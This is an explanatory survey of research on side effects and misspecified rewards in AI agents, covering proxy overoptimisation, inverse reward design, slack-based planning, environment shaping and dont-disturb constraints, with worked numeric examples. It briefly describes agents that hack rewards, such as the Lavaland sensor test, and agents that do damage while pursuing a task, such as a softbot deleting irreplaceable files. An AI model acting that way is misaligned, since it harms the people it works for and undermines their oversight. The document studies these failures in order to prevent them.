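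Suppose a delivery robot's owner values delivery speed, a, and the condition of the room, b, where negative values of b mean damage. The owner's utility is U = 8√a + b, and a + b can't exceed 20, so each further unit of speed lowers the room's condition by one unit. The robot starts at a = 4, and its proxy is a alone.

| Speed a | Condition b | Owner's utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 16 | 4 | 36 |
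| 36 | −16 | 32 |
| 100 | −80 | 0 |
| 144 | −124 | −28 |

At first the owner gains, because deliveries were slow and the room was in better condition than it needed to be. The gain peaks at a = 16 and is gone by a = 36, after which the owner is worse off than before the robot started. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it gives the robot no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for any number of features, under several assumptions. They assume that the person prefers more of every feature, and that increasing any feature uses up some of what the others need. They also assume that the proxy never changes and that the robot pursues it as far as possible. Under these assumptions, if the robot settles in a final state, every feature that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. The loss can become arbitrarily large only if two further conditions hold.

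The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This is typically true when each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before, as with speed in the example. If the owner's utility were 2a + b instead, every unit of speed would be worth two units of the room's condition, and the robot could keep trading the room's condition for speed forever without doing harm.

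The second is that at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. If the room's condition couldn't drop below 0, the robot would stop at a = 20, where the owner's utility is about 35.8, slightly below the peak of 36 but well above the starting value of 32. This might be true of a neglected room with nothing breakable in it, but it isn't true of a room that contains a vase or a person.

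The theorem holds however the robot optimises, provided it goes far enough, so one remedy is to stop it earlier. The paper supposes that the person can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. At each interval, the proxy should contain the features that the person currently cares about most, relative to the resources they use. In the example, a further unit of speed is worth 4/√a and a unit of the room's condition is worth 1. Speed matters more until a = 16, where the two are equal and the owner should switch the robot off.

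For this to work, the robot mustn't waste resources or prevent the person from changing its proxy. It also has to change the world slowly enough for the person to react. A phase transition could violate that last condition. An owner who checks every hour can notice a room getting slightly worse each hour, but might not catch a robot that finds a new way of working between checks.

The other remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to make the robot keep every omitted feature at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, this would keep the room at b = 16, but the robot could not speed up because the 20 units are already in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this remedy to be difficult in practice, since the robot would have to protect a large set of features that nobody has listed.

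### Treating the written reward as evidence

The agent could also allow for mistakes in the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that it treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, taking into account the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never considered.

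The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

where β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward. Since the training maps contain no lava, a reward that punishes lava heavily and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. Alice's proxy is therefore equally good evidence for both, even if she literally wrote a weight of 0 for lava.

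Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct path takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes 8. If the true weight of lava is −10, 0 or +10, the direct path is worth −6, 4 or 14, and the detour is worth 2 in each case. If all three weights are equally likely, the direct path averages 4, so a robot that maximised expected reward would drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The direct path's worst case is −6, so the robot takes the detour.

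The researchers tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while 5 percent of the squares on the test maps were lava. The researchers compared how often a robot using their method entered lava with how often a robot that took the proxy reward literally did. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The literal robot might drive through the lava, but the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided it.

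A second version tested reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot could go to the lava squares, but the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected.

Both versions gave the robot features that distinguish the new terrain, which a real designer would probably not have provided. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator and received only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. When the researchers fitted the proxy directly to these numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When they first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every robot did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label a lava square as a target. For inverse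 reward design, the difficulty was that the robot's behaviour in training now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. The method had to find a weighted sum that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot cautious enough to avoid whatever is unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. In the example above, it takes the detour even if the true weight of lava is +10.

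A more serious objection is that inverse reward design assumes the reward was right in training. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes it as a method for rewards that work in the training environments. Alice's reward worked there and failed only when the terrain changed. But the reward for average speed failed on the road the researchers wrote it for, as the CoastRunners score did in its own game. A capable agent that applied inverse reward design to the merge would work out that the proxy leads to stopping, and would take this as evidence that the designer wanted the car to stop. A low β would weaken that inference but not reverse it.

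The agent might make the right inference if it knew what the designer had expected the proxy to produce. A designer who had seen only small networks would have expected a merge. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) develops this idea. It traces wrong rewards to users' mistaken beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to work out what a reward implies, then uses these causes to choose questions that reveal what the user originally wanted.

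In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) also have the agent ask questions. It repeatedly asks the designer to compare candidate reward functions, choosing the comparisons it expects to be most informative about the true one. This substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them, so designers don't need to find a single formula that works everywhere.

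These methods can recover a reward only if the agent can represent it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives each terrain as red, green and blue values and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of these values. Probably no such sum comes close to what Alice wants, and if none does, no amount of evidence about her intentions will lead the robot to a reward that matches them.

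## The box-pushing robot: damage that the agent's model leaves out

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The shortest path crosses a rug, and the box leaves dirt on it. The robot's model contains everything that matters for moving the box, such as its position and the time each move takes, but has no penalty for dirtying the rug because the designers overlooked that effect. The paper's other example is a driverless car that splashes pedestrians. The car's model gives a penalty of 2 for crossing a square slowly and 1 for crossing it fast, so driving through puddles at speed is optimal in that model, just as pushing the box over the rug is optimal in the robot's.

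In inverse reward design, the agent reconsiders the designer's reward. Here that reward is incomplete but not wrong, since the owner does want the box moved quickly. The three researchers therefore keep it and add a separate penalty, which the robot learns after it starts work.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines side effects as changes in the real world, because a plan can have effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. A change to the room can therefore be a side effect even if the robot didn't predict it.

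### Missing information and missing penalties

The Florida robot vacuum cleaner is a real counterpart of the rug example, since its model presumably did not distinguish animal faeces from ordinary dirt. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues also describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia, and developers who all sleep in beds could easily miss it.

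The cars that stopped for seagulls in Boston had a different fault. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each second it waits and 1,000 for hitting something. If its model predicts that a bird will stay put however close the car comes, waiting is the better policy, because edging forward would end in a collision. If the model predicts that the bird will fly off, edging forward is better. The reward is the same in both cases, so the fault was in the prediction rather than the objective. Engineers later improved the prediction.

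A better prediction alone would not save the rug, because the robot would still have no penalty for dirtying it.

### The task first, then the damage

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced a three-step method for supplying the missing penalty.

1. The robot solves the task alone and records the lowest expected cost, C*.
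2. It collects feedback about the damage its actions cause. From this it trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty for each action in each state, including states that the feedback didn't cover.
3. It plans again. Among the policies with an expected task cost of at most C* + δ, it picks the one with the lowest expected penalty.

The slack δ is the most task performance that the robot may give up to avoid side effects. The penalty for side effects matters only among policies that do the task well enough, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. Planning researchers call this ordering lexicographic for this reason.

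Suppose the robot can choose between three routes:

| Route | Task cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 10 | 8 |
| Over one corner of the rug | 14 | 2 |
| Around the rug | 18 | 0 |

The lowest cost is 10. If the slack applies to the route as a whole, the robot chooses as follows:

- Slack 0: only the route that costs 10 is allowed, and the penalty is 8.
- Slack 5: routes that cost up to 15 are allowed, so the robot crosses the corner, for a penalty of 2.
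- Slack 8: all three routes are allowed, so the robot goes around the rug and causes no damage.

A designer could instead add the penalty to the cost, multiplied by a weight w. The robot would then cross the corner if w was between 2/3 and 2, go straight across if w was lower, and go around if it was higher. To set w, the designer has to decide how many seconds of delay a dirty patch is worth, whereas setting the slack only requires deciding how much longer the owner is willing to wait. Saisubramanian and colleagues also prefer the slack because a weighted sum may give no guarantee about the task.

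The robot can calculate the smallest slack that lets it avoid all the damage. It removes every harmful action, solves the task again and subtracts the original cost from the new one, which in the example gives 18 − 10 = 8. If no plan remains, the damage is unavoidable and the owner has to choose a slack.

Using all of the calculated slack can add more cost than the reduction in penalty justifies. Here the first 4 units of extra cost remove 6 units of penalty, and the next 4 remove only 2. The method doesn't weigh cost against penalty, so it will use the whole slack even for a tiny improvement. The 2022 paper suggests showing the owner the results for several slack values.

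### How the robot learns the penalty

The researchers compared several kinds of feedback in simulated versions of the rug and puddle examples, on 15-by-15 grids. Mild damage carried a penalty of 5 and severe damage a penalty of 10. The feedback came from an oracle, a source of correct answers, instead of a person. The table gives the results for damage that the robot could avoid.

| Feedback | How it works | Result | Bias or drawback |
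|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The person states the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction with 500 queries | People can rarely give exact penalties |
| Strict approval | The person rejects every harmful action | Large reduction with 500 queries | Mild and severe damage look the same |
| Lenient approval | The person rejects only severely harmful actions | Less effective than strict approval | The robot never learns about mild damage |
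| Corrections | The person watches, stops the robot and names a better action | Needs few samples | The robot treats all other actions in that state as harmful |
| Demonstrations | The person performs the whole task | Unreliable even with more demonstrations, but better than no feedback | The robot treats every departure from the demonstration as harmful |
| Exploration | The robot tries random actions 10, 50 or 90 percent of the time | Works within a reasonable number of episodes at all three rates | Samples cluster around the robot's usual route |

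Suppose a person demonstrates the task by walking around the left side of the rug, while the robot's route passes safely on the right. The robot marks its route as harmful because it differs from the demonstration. It also learns nothing about the parts of the room that the person never entered.

Exploration is biased too, but the bias matters less because the robot mostly needs to know about the squares near its usual route, so a narrow sample is often enough. But random actions can be dangerous in a real car, so the researchers assume that this learning happens in a simulator to which someone has already added the penalties.

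The ranking changed in rooms with no harmless route. The researchers set the slack at 15 percent of the task cost, because avoiding damage, where possible, had typically required no more than that. Strict approval did worse in these rooms because it marks every route as harmful, which gives the robot no way to pick the least harmful one. Demonstrations did as well as most other methods.

Later work tries to get more out of each answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has the robot choose the type of feedback as it learns, by estimating how far an answer would shift its beliefs. If P is the belief before the answer and Q the belief after it, the paper measures the shift as

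D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

If the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, an answer that moves the probabilities to 90 and 10 percent has a value of about 0.51, using natural logarithms. An answer that moves them to 60 and 40 percent has a value of about 0.02 and is hardly worth interrupting anyone for.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) reduces the work of giving feedback by asking a person to judge longer stretches of behaviour, and only those unlike the ones already judged. Its feedback was also simulated, and real people's answers are often noisy, according to the paper.

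In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. The method uses these stops to build a warning system that is guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of future errors. A warning can switch the robot to a backup mode. At 90 percent, about one error in ten can still pass without a warning.

### Where the slack method fails

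The robot can learn a penalty for dirtying rugs only if its state records where the rugs are. The 2022 paper tested this by removing the surface type from the robot's state, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. Pushes that looked identical to the robot were now penalized only some of the time, and the robot became worse at avoiding damage. Suppose a quarter of the squares are rug and each push over rug carries a penalty of 10. The robot's best prediction is then the average, a penalty of 2.5 for every push. This gives it a reason to take the shortest route, which crosses the rug.

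Another fault lies in how the method spends its slack. The worked example compared whole routes, but the planner applies the slack one state at a time. In each state, it allows an action only if its expected task value is within

(1 − γ) × δ

of the best action's value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 5, the allowance is 0.25. Turning off towards the corner of the rug uses up more than that at a single junction. The planner rules it out, even though the finished route would be within the slack.

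*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem in two tiny rooms. The robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, at a cost of 5, which was exactly the available slack. But with γ = 0.99, the older method allowed only 0.05 in each state, so it never wrapped the box, even with a perfect model of the side effects. The paper's own planner applies the slack to the total cost and did wrap the box.

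In larger rooms, the older method with a perfect model still caused damage in about 97 percent of runs. This is hard to reconcile with the large reductions in the 2022 paper. The earlier tests used a discount factor of 0.95, which makes the allowance five times as large, but that may not fully explain the difference.

These planners at least have a model of how their actions move them through the room. Reinforcement learners that rank objectives in this way face further difficulties. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Bellman equation, the formula for V that ordinary methods rely on, doesn't apply to such tasks. Some earlier methods for these tasks failed even to reach the goal.

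The most important limit comes from putting the task first. At a slack of 0, the robot goes straight across the rug whether the penalty is 8 or 8 million, because it excludes slower routes before considering the penalty. At a slack of 5, it accepts a penalty of 2 even though a harmless route exists. An owner can tolerate this if the penalty represents a dirty corner, but not if it represents an injured child.

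Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict the method to damage that isn't safety-critical. They suggest that safety-critical cases may need the opposite order, minimising harm before task cost. A robot that did this in the example would go around the rug however long the detour was. Learning on the job would still be a problem, because the robot gets some of the feedback described above only after it has done something harmful.

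### Changing the room

A person can also roll up the rug. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) proposes that the robot keep optimising its task while a person makes small changes to its surroundings. The robot needs no information about side effects, so the method works even if the robot's state doesn't record rugs. It can also prevent damage that would be unavoidable in the original room, for example when a rug covers the whole floor.

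The 2022 paper describes the procedure. The robot plans its task and shows the person some sample runs. The person estimates the damage and, if it is too high, picks the change with the greatest

reduction in penalty − cost of the change

The robot then plans again in the altered room. If it can no longer complete the task within its slack, or if the damage hasn't decreased, the person undoes the change and tries another.

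In the simulated room, removing a rug cost 0.4 per unit of its area, and covering it with a protective sheet cost 0.2 per unit. Suppose the robot would cause damage worth 5 on a rug of 10 units. Removing the rug gains 5 − 4 = 1 and covering it gains 5 − 2 = 3, so the person covers it. For a rug of 30 units, removal costs 12 and covering costs 6, both more than the damage they prevent. But the sheet protects the rug on every run, so if the person spreads its cost over 10 runs, covering costs 0.6 per run and gains 4.4.

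Another advantage of covering the rug with a sheet is that it doesn't change the robot's route, because the robot's model leaves out rugs. The person can therefore be sure that the task will go as before. Blocking off the rug would force the robot to find a new path.

The researchers tested 24 possible changes. After at most five sample runs, the procedure found one that eliminated the damage without slowing the robot. Limiting the search to three sufficiently different changes worked about as well and halved the number of changes tried. Learning from 500 pieces of feedback failed in the same rooms, but the comparison favoured shaping because the robot had no slack and its state didn't record the rug.

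In a driving test, the possible changes included filling potholes and lowering speed limits. The procedure eliminated the damage after ten sample runs when it could consider every change, and reduced it when it could consider only four. The car needed a slack of 25 percent because it had to slow down or take a longer route.

These simulations assume that somebody has listed suitable changes, can carry them out and can predict the robot's behaviour from a few runs. A permanent change may also get in the way of a later task or another robot. The method seems most useful for a robot that does one job repeatedly in a place its owner controls, such as a warehouse.

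### What users are willing to accept

The slack and the changes to the room both depend on people's patience. Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of 500 people who completed a preliminary questionnaire, she and her colleagues invited 300 to answer questions about two machines, and they received 183 valid responses for each. One machine was a vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor, and the other was a driverless car that drives fast through potholes and brakes harshly at stop signs.

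Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects, but wanted the machines to minimise them. They would generally accept slower performance in return, more so for the car than for the vacuum cleaner. Saisubramanian's explanation is that human drivers also take a longer route to avoid a bumpy road. Respondents were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking out safe areas or rearranging their surroundings.

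This supports using slack for such damage. But the respondents only said what they would do, and agreeing in a questionnaire is easier than correcting a vacuum cleaner every evening. Their answers also don't identify a suitable slack for any particular household.

### Damage that builds up

The slack method assumes that each penalty depends only on a single action in a single state. But a passenger might forgive the car for splashing someone once and object if it does so throughout the journey. Srivastava and colleagues study this kind of damage, which depends on the history of a run. In their version of the rug example, the damage is mild if the robot dirties up to 25 percent of the rug and severe if it dirties more.

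A fixed penalty per square can't represent damage whose severity depends on the total number of dirty squares. On a rug of 20 squares, the sixth dirty square turns mild damage into severe damage, but it would carry the same penalty as the fifth. The designer could add the condition of every square to the robot's state, but that would multiply the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million.

The researchers instead give the robot a finite-state controller, a small memory with a fixed number of nodes. After each action, a labelling function outputs a few facts, such as "fast" and "puddle", and the controller moves to another node. At the end of the run, the controller predicts no damage, mild damage or severe damage based on its last move. The robot learns the probabilities of these moves and predictions from past runs that a person or another source has labelled.

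Trained on 75 labelled runs, an eight-node memory correctly classified 91.4 percent of new box-pushing runs, compared with 67 percent for a four-node memory. For driving, a seven-node memory trained on 300 runs classified 89.3 percent correctly. Each of the planner's states pairs a room state with a memory node, so eight nodes multiply the number of states by only eight. The planner minimises the task cost while limiting the total slack and how often each type of damage may occur.

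The table shows the percentage of runs with severe damage when the researchers set those limits at zero.

| Task | Ignoring side effects | Older method, perfect model, 20% slack | New method, 20% slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Driving | 100 | 99 | 0 |

The new method also eliminated the mild damage. With only 15 percent slack, it found no plan for the box. Finding no plan is arguably the better failure, because the owner learns that the limits conflict before the robot dirties anything.

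These are strong results for a memory that misclassifies roughly one run in ten, although the tasks are small. The researchers also provided the labelling function, which picked out puddles, pedestrians and speed, so a designer would have to think of puddles beforehand to write it.

### Damage that robots cause together

Robots can cause a side effect together even when no single robot does anything wrong. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) consider warehouse robots that carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot leaves room for people to pass, but several with large shelves block the way. Each robot plans only its own task, but the penalty for the side effect depends on what all of them do.

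Their method, RECON, has a central monitor calculate the joint penalty and divide it among the robots. For each robot i, it works out how far the penalty would have fallen if only the features under that robot's control had been different, for example if it had carried a smaller shelf. With R for the current joint penalty, R* for the largest possible one and Rᵢ for the lowest that robot i could have achieved, the formulas are

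bᵢ = ½ (R* + ε + R − Rᵢ)

blame of robot i = R × bᵢ / (sum of all b)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each robot then plans again, with its task first and its share of the penalty second.

Suppose the largest possible penalty is 10 and three robots in a corridor have a joint penalty of 6. Two carry large shelves, and either could have lowered the penalty to 3. The third could not have lowered it. If we ignore ε, the values of b are 6.5, 6.5 and 5, and the robots receive about 2.17, 2.17 and 1.67 of the blame. The third robot is penalised less, as intended, but still gets more than a quarter of the total for damage it could not have reduced.

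Even so, RECON and its variants produced lower penalties than the alternatives in three simulated settings when half the robots changed their policies. The best variant was also tested on two TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots, in a building whose layout made some damage inevitable. The share of states with side effects fell from 40.33 percent to 10.33 percent. A competing method that gives each robot a reward for being considerate raised the share to 46.83 percent. The test was small, with only two robots, and the monitor needs a model of the side effects before it can assign blame.

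*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do favours for other teams. In what the paper calls trap favours, the penalty reduced the rate of harm to absent teams from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5, and the requesters' success fell by the same amount. The experiment also tested automatic reports of errors that earlier actions had caused, including a version that identified the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such reports can help agents choose safer ways to grant a favour instead of refusing it.

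### Models that leave things out on purpose

Designers also omit things deliberately, because a full model can take too long to solve. A reduced model ignores some possible outcomes of each action. If an ignored outcome happens, the agent has no plan for its new situation and must stop to make one.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, describe a robot on a pavement that has a 10 percent chance of sliding into the road at high speed and a 2 percent chance at low speed. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome leaves out the possibility of sliding, so if the robot does slide, it has to work out a new plan while in traffic.

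The remedy is to use the full model near danger and the simple one elsewhere. A person first describes the states in which stopping to plan is unsafe. The planner then uses short random walks to estimate how likely each state is to lead to an unsafe one. In the tests, it used the full model wherever the estimate was at least 25 percent.

In simulations of electric cars trading power with the grid, based on charging records from an American university, the simplest model led to an average of 12 to 20 unsafe states, while the mixed model led to none. The mixed model's costs were 5 to 11 percent above the optimum, compared with 28 to 39 percent for the simplest model, and it still cut planning time by 21 to 46 percent. It did less well on a simulated racetrack, where it reduced the average number of unsafe states in one problem only from 26.2 to 17. A model that kept two outcomes for every action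 reduced the number to 11.6.

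## The file-deleting software agent: constraints in symbolic planning

The slack method puts the task first and avoids damage only where the task allows it. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed that avoiding the most serious kinds of damage should come before the task. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over the law that robots must obey orders.

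Their main example is a thought experiment about a software agent, or softbot, whose task is to bring disk use below 90 percent. It succeeds, but only by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of scientific papers, without copying them to tape. In their other example, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

Suppose the disk holds 100 megabytes, of which 91 are in use. Deleting a 2-megabyte file called paper.tex brings disk use down to 89 percent in one action. Copying the file to tape first takes two actions in total. A planner that minimises the number of actions therefore deletes the file without copying it, just as it pushes the box through the vase.

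Weld and Etzioni chose constraints, which can express less than a utility function but fit easily into existing planning algorithms. They rejected a utility function, which ranks states of the world by how good they are, because the planner would have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case would have to examine every plan. They also rejected having the agent prove each action harmless before executing it, because that would take far too much computation.

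### What the agent must not disturb and what it must put back

A dont-disturb constraint names a condition that no action may newly violate. For the disk agent, Weld and Etzioni write

dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

where ∨ means "or" and f can be any file. Each file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every file that meets this condition at the start, the condition still holds after each action. The constraint overrides the user's order, so if the agent can free space only by deleting files that have no copy, it should refuse.

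The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations. If a constraint protects a user's files from being read by others, and one file is already readable, the agent may leave that file as it is. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so a designer can add any number of them without creating a contradiction. But if constraints require a condition to be true over some period, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of them is consistent.

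A restore constraint is weaker, because it applies only when the plan ends. With restore(compressed(f)), the agent may uncompress a file to search it but should compress it again afterwards. Similar constraints could make a household robot close drawers and hang up the phone. If the agent can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it still carries out the order.

Dont-disturb constraints therefore take priority over the goal, which takes priority over restore constraints. The designer can rank preventing lost files above the task and preventing untidy ones below it, whereas the slack method ranks preventing any damage below the task. A dont-disturb constraint is also stricter than a limit on average harm, because it applies to every step of every run.

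### Four repairs for a dangerous action

Weld and Etzioni assume a planner that builds a plan by adding actions one at a time, each to achieve the goal or a precondition of another action. Before adding an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint to work out when the effect would violate the constraint. The Unix command `rm paper.tex` deletes paper.tex, so it violates the tape constraint if the file has no copy on tape.

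If a violation is possible, the planner has four possible repairs:

| Repair | When the planner can use it | Result for `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Fails, because paper.tex existed at the start |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Fails, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | Another step can ensure that the effect doesn't violate the constraint | Works if the agent copies paper.tex to tape first |
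| Refuse | Always | The planner drops the command and looks for another way to free space |

Disavowal would work for a temporary file that the agent created itself. The file didn't exist at the start, so deleting it only returns the disk to its earlier state. Confrontation would work for a compression program that deletes the original file only if an option is on. The planner would add a step that turns the option off.

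The planner either archives paper.tex to tape and then deletes it, or leaves it on the disk. If the tape drive is broken, the planner has to leave the file there. It can then look for files that already have tape copies and delete those instead. If there are none and it has no other way to free space, the disk stays 91 percent full.

Each check takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of conditions in the constraint. The deletion changes one fact and the tape constraint has two conditions, so the planner makes about two comparisons. An action with 20 effects and a constraint with 10 conditions would need about 200, which is still quick.

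The constraints' effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to consider, which may save time, but the planner may also need to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop searching. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022) addresses a similar problem, in which a condition must stay false throughout the plan. Its planner learns during the search which states make a violation inevitable, so it can abandon them early. In a large experiment, the paper's techniques often did better than discarding only states that already violated the condition.

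### Why cleaning up afterwards can fail

For restore constraints, Weld and Etzioni divide planning into two phases. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring restore constraints. It then looks for each effect of the plan's actions that violates a restore constraint and adds a goal to reverse it. If it can't achieve one of these clean-up goals, it moves on to the next. It also checks the clean-up actions for violations, since wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor.

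This can fail because the planner chooses how to reach the goal before it considers what it must restore. Suppose the agent has to find an address in an unread email, and a restore constraint covers the email's unread status. The agent could reach the goal by opening the email in a mail program that irreversibly marks it as read, or by searching the mail file directly. If the planner chooses the mail program in the first phase, it can't restore the unread status in the second.

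The planner could go back and try the other plan, but Weld and Etzioni warn that it might then search through every way of achieving the goal. They report that this didn't happen in the cases they investigated. For example, a software agent had no difficulty searching old mail files and compressing them again. One reason they give is that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Another, they conjecture, is that the planner can usually achieve clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. When both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals.

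That is reassuring when the risk is untidiness, but the two-phase method is least reliable when an action is irreversible. A designer who can't tolerate a particular loss should therefore use dont-disturb to protect against it, even if the loss seems unlikely.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends on standard assumptions of classical planning, namely that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a single, predictable result. The designer must also list all of each action's effects, including indirect ones, and so must solve the ramification problem.

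These assumptions could fail on a shared computer. If the records show a tape copy of paper.tex but the tape is blank, the planner finds no violation and deletes the only copy. If a colleague rewrites the paper after the agent archives it, the tape holds an old version. Weld and Etzioni name a static world and complete information as the most important assumptions to weaken.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent is guaranteed to avoid only the harms that its constraints rule out. The tape constraint protects a file's existence but not its contents. It would allow the agent to empty paper.tex, which would free the same 2 megabytes and leave a file of that name on the disk. The designer could add a second constraint to protect the contents, but would first have to think of it.

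Some kinds of harm are also hard to express as constraints of this form. An agent may have to use up a resource to do its job, and Weld and Etzioni suggest a constraint called min-consume that would make it use as little as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least may again require examining every plan. Weld and Etzioni also discuss agents that prevent people from harming themselves, as a computer does when it asks whether a user really wants to delete everything, but they suspect users would find this extremely annoying. An agent that doesn't know what a person is trying to do might also tidy up while that person is still working.

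### Locking whatever the user hasn't mentioned

A designer who lists forbidden changes has to anticipate them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) instead allows the agent to change only what the user has explicitly permitted.

Their agent divides the features of its world into three sets. It knows that it may change free features, such as its own position, and that it must not change locked ones, such as the condition of a priceless vase. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. It then solves

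maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the reward and x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The values of x have to follow the rules by which actions lead from state to state, and x must be 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. This works like dont-disturb rather than restore, because the agent may not open an unknown door even if it closes the door behind it.

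This caution may leave the agent with no way to do its job, or only a very slow one, so it asks the user about some of the unknown features. Asking about all of them would be tedious, so Zhang and colleagues first remove those that can't matter. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The algorithm finds the best policy with all the unknown features unlocked, which crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet and plans again, and the new policy moves a box and opens a door. By continuing to lock features that its policies would change, it finds every feature that could affect the choice of policy. The policies it finds all leave the same box and the same door untouched, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

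Suppose a robot can reach the switch by two quick routes. Both go through a closed door, but then one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The robot doesn't know whether it may open the door, dirty the carpet or move the box. It also knows a slow route that changes nothing. The carpet route would save 10 minutes over the slow route, and the box route would save 6.

If the robot can ask about only two features, Zhang and colleagues have it choose the pair with the smallest maximum regret. The regret is the time that it loses, in the worst case, compared with having asked about the best other pair:

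| Features in the question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Door and carpet | The user permits the door and the box but not the carpet | 6 minutes |
| Door and box | The user permits the door and the carpet but not the box | 10 minutes |
| Carpet and box | The user permits the door and the carpet | 10 minutes |

The robot asks about the door and the carpet. Asking about the carpet and the box is useless, because the robot can't use either route without permission to open the door.

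Suppose there is no slow route, so the robot has no policy that it knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. The paper's example has the same structure as the two routes above. The user permits a change to the feature that both routes need (the door) with probability 0.5, and to each of the others with probability 0.6.

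If the robot asks about the door first, there is a 50 percent chance that the answer is no, and it can stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about the carpet and, if the user says no, about the box. The expected number of questions is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

A simpler rule is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature, which is the carpet. If the user permits the carpet, the robot asks about the door and then stops. If not, it asks about the box, and asks about the door only if the user permits the box:

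0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24

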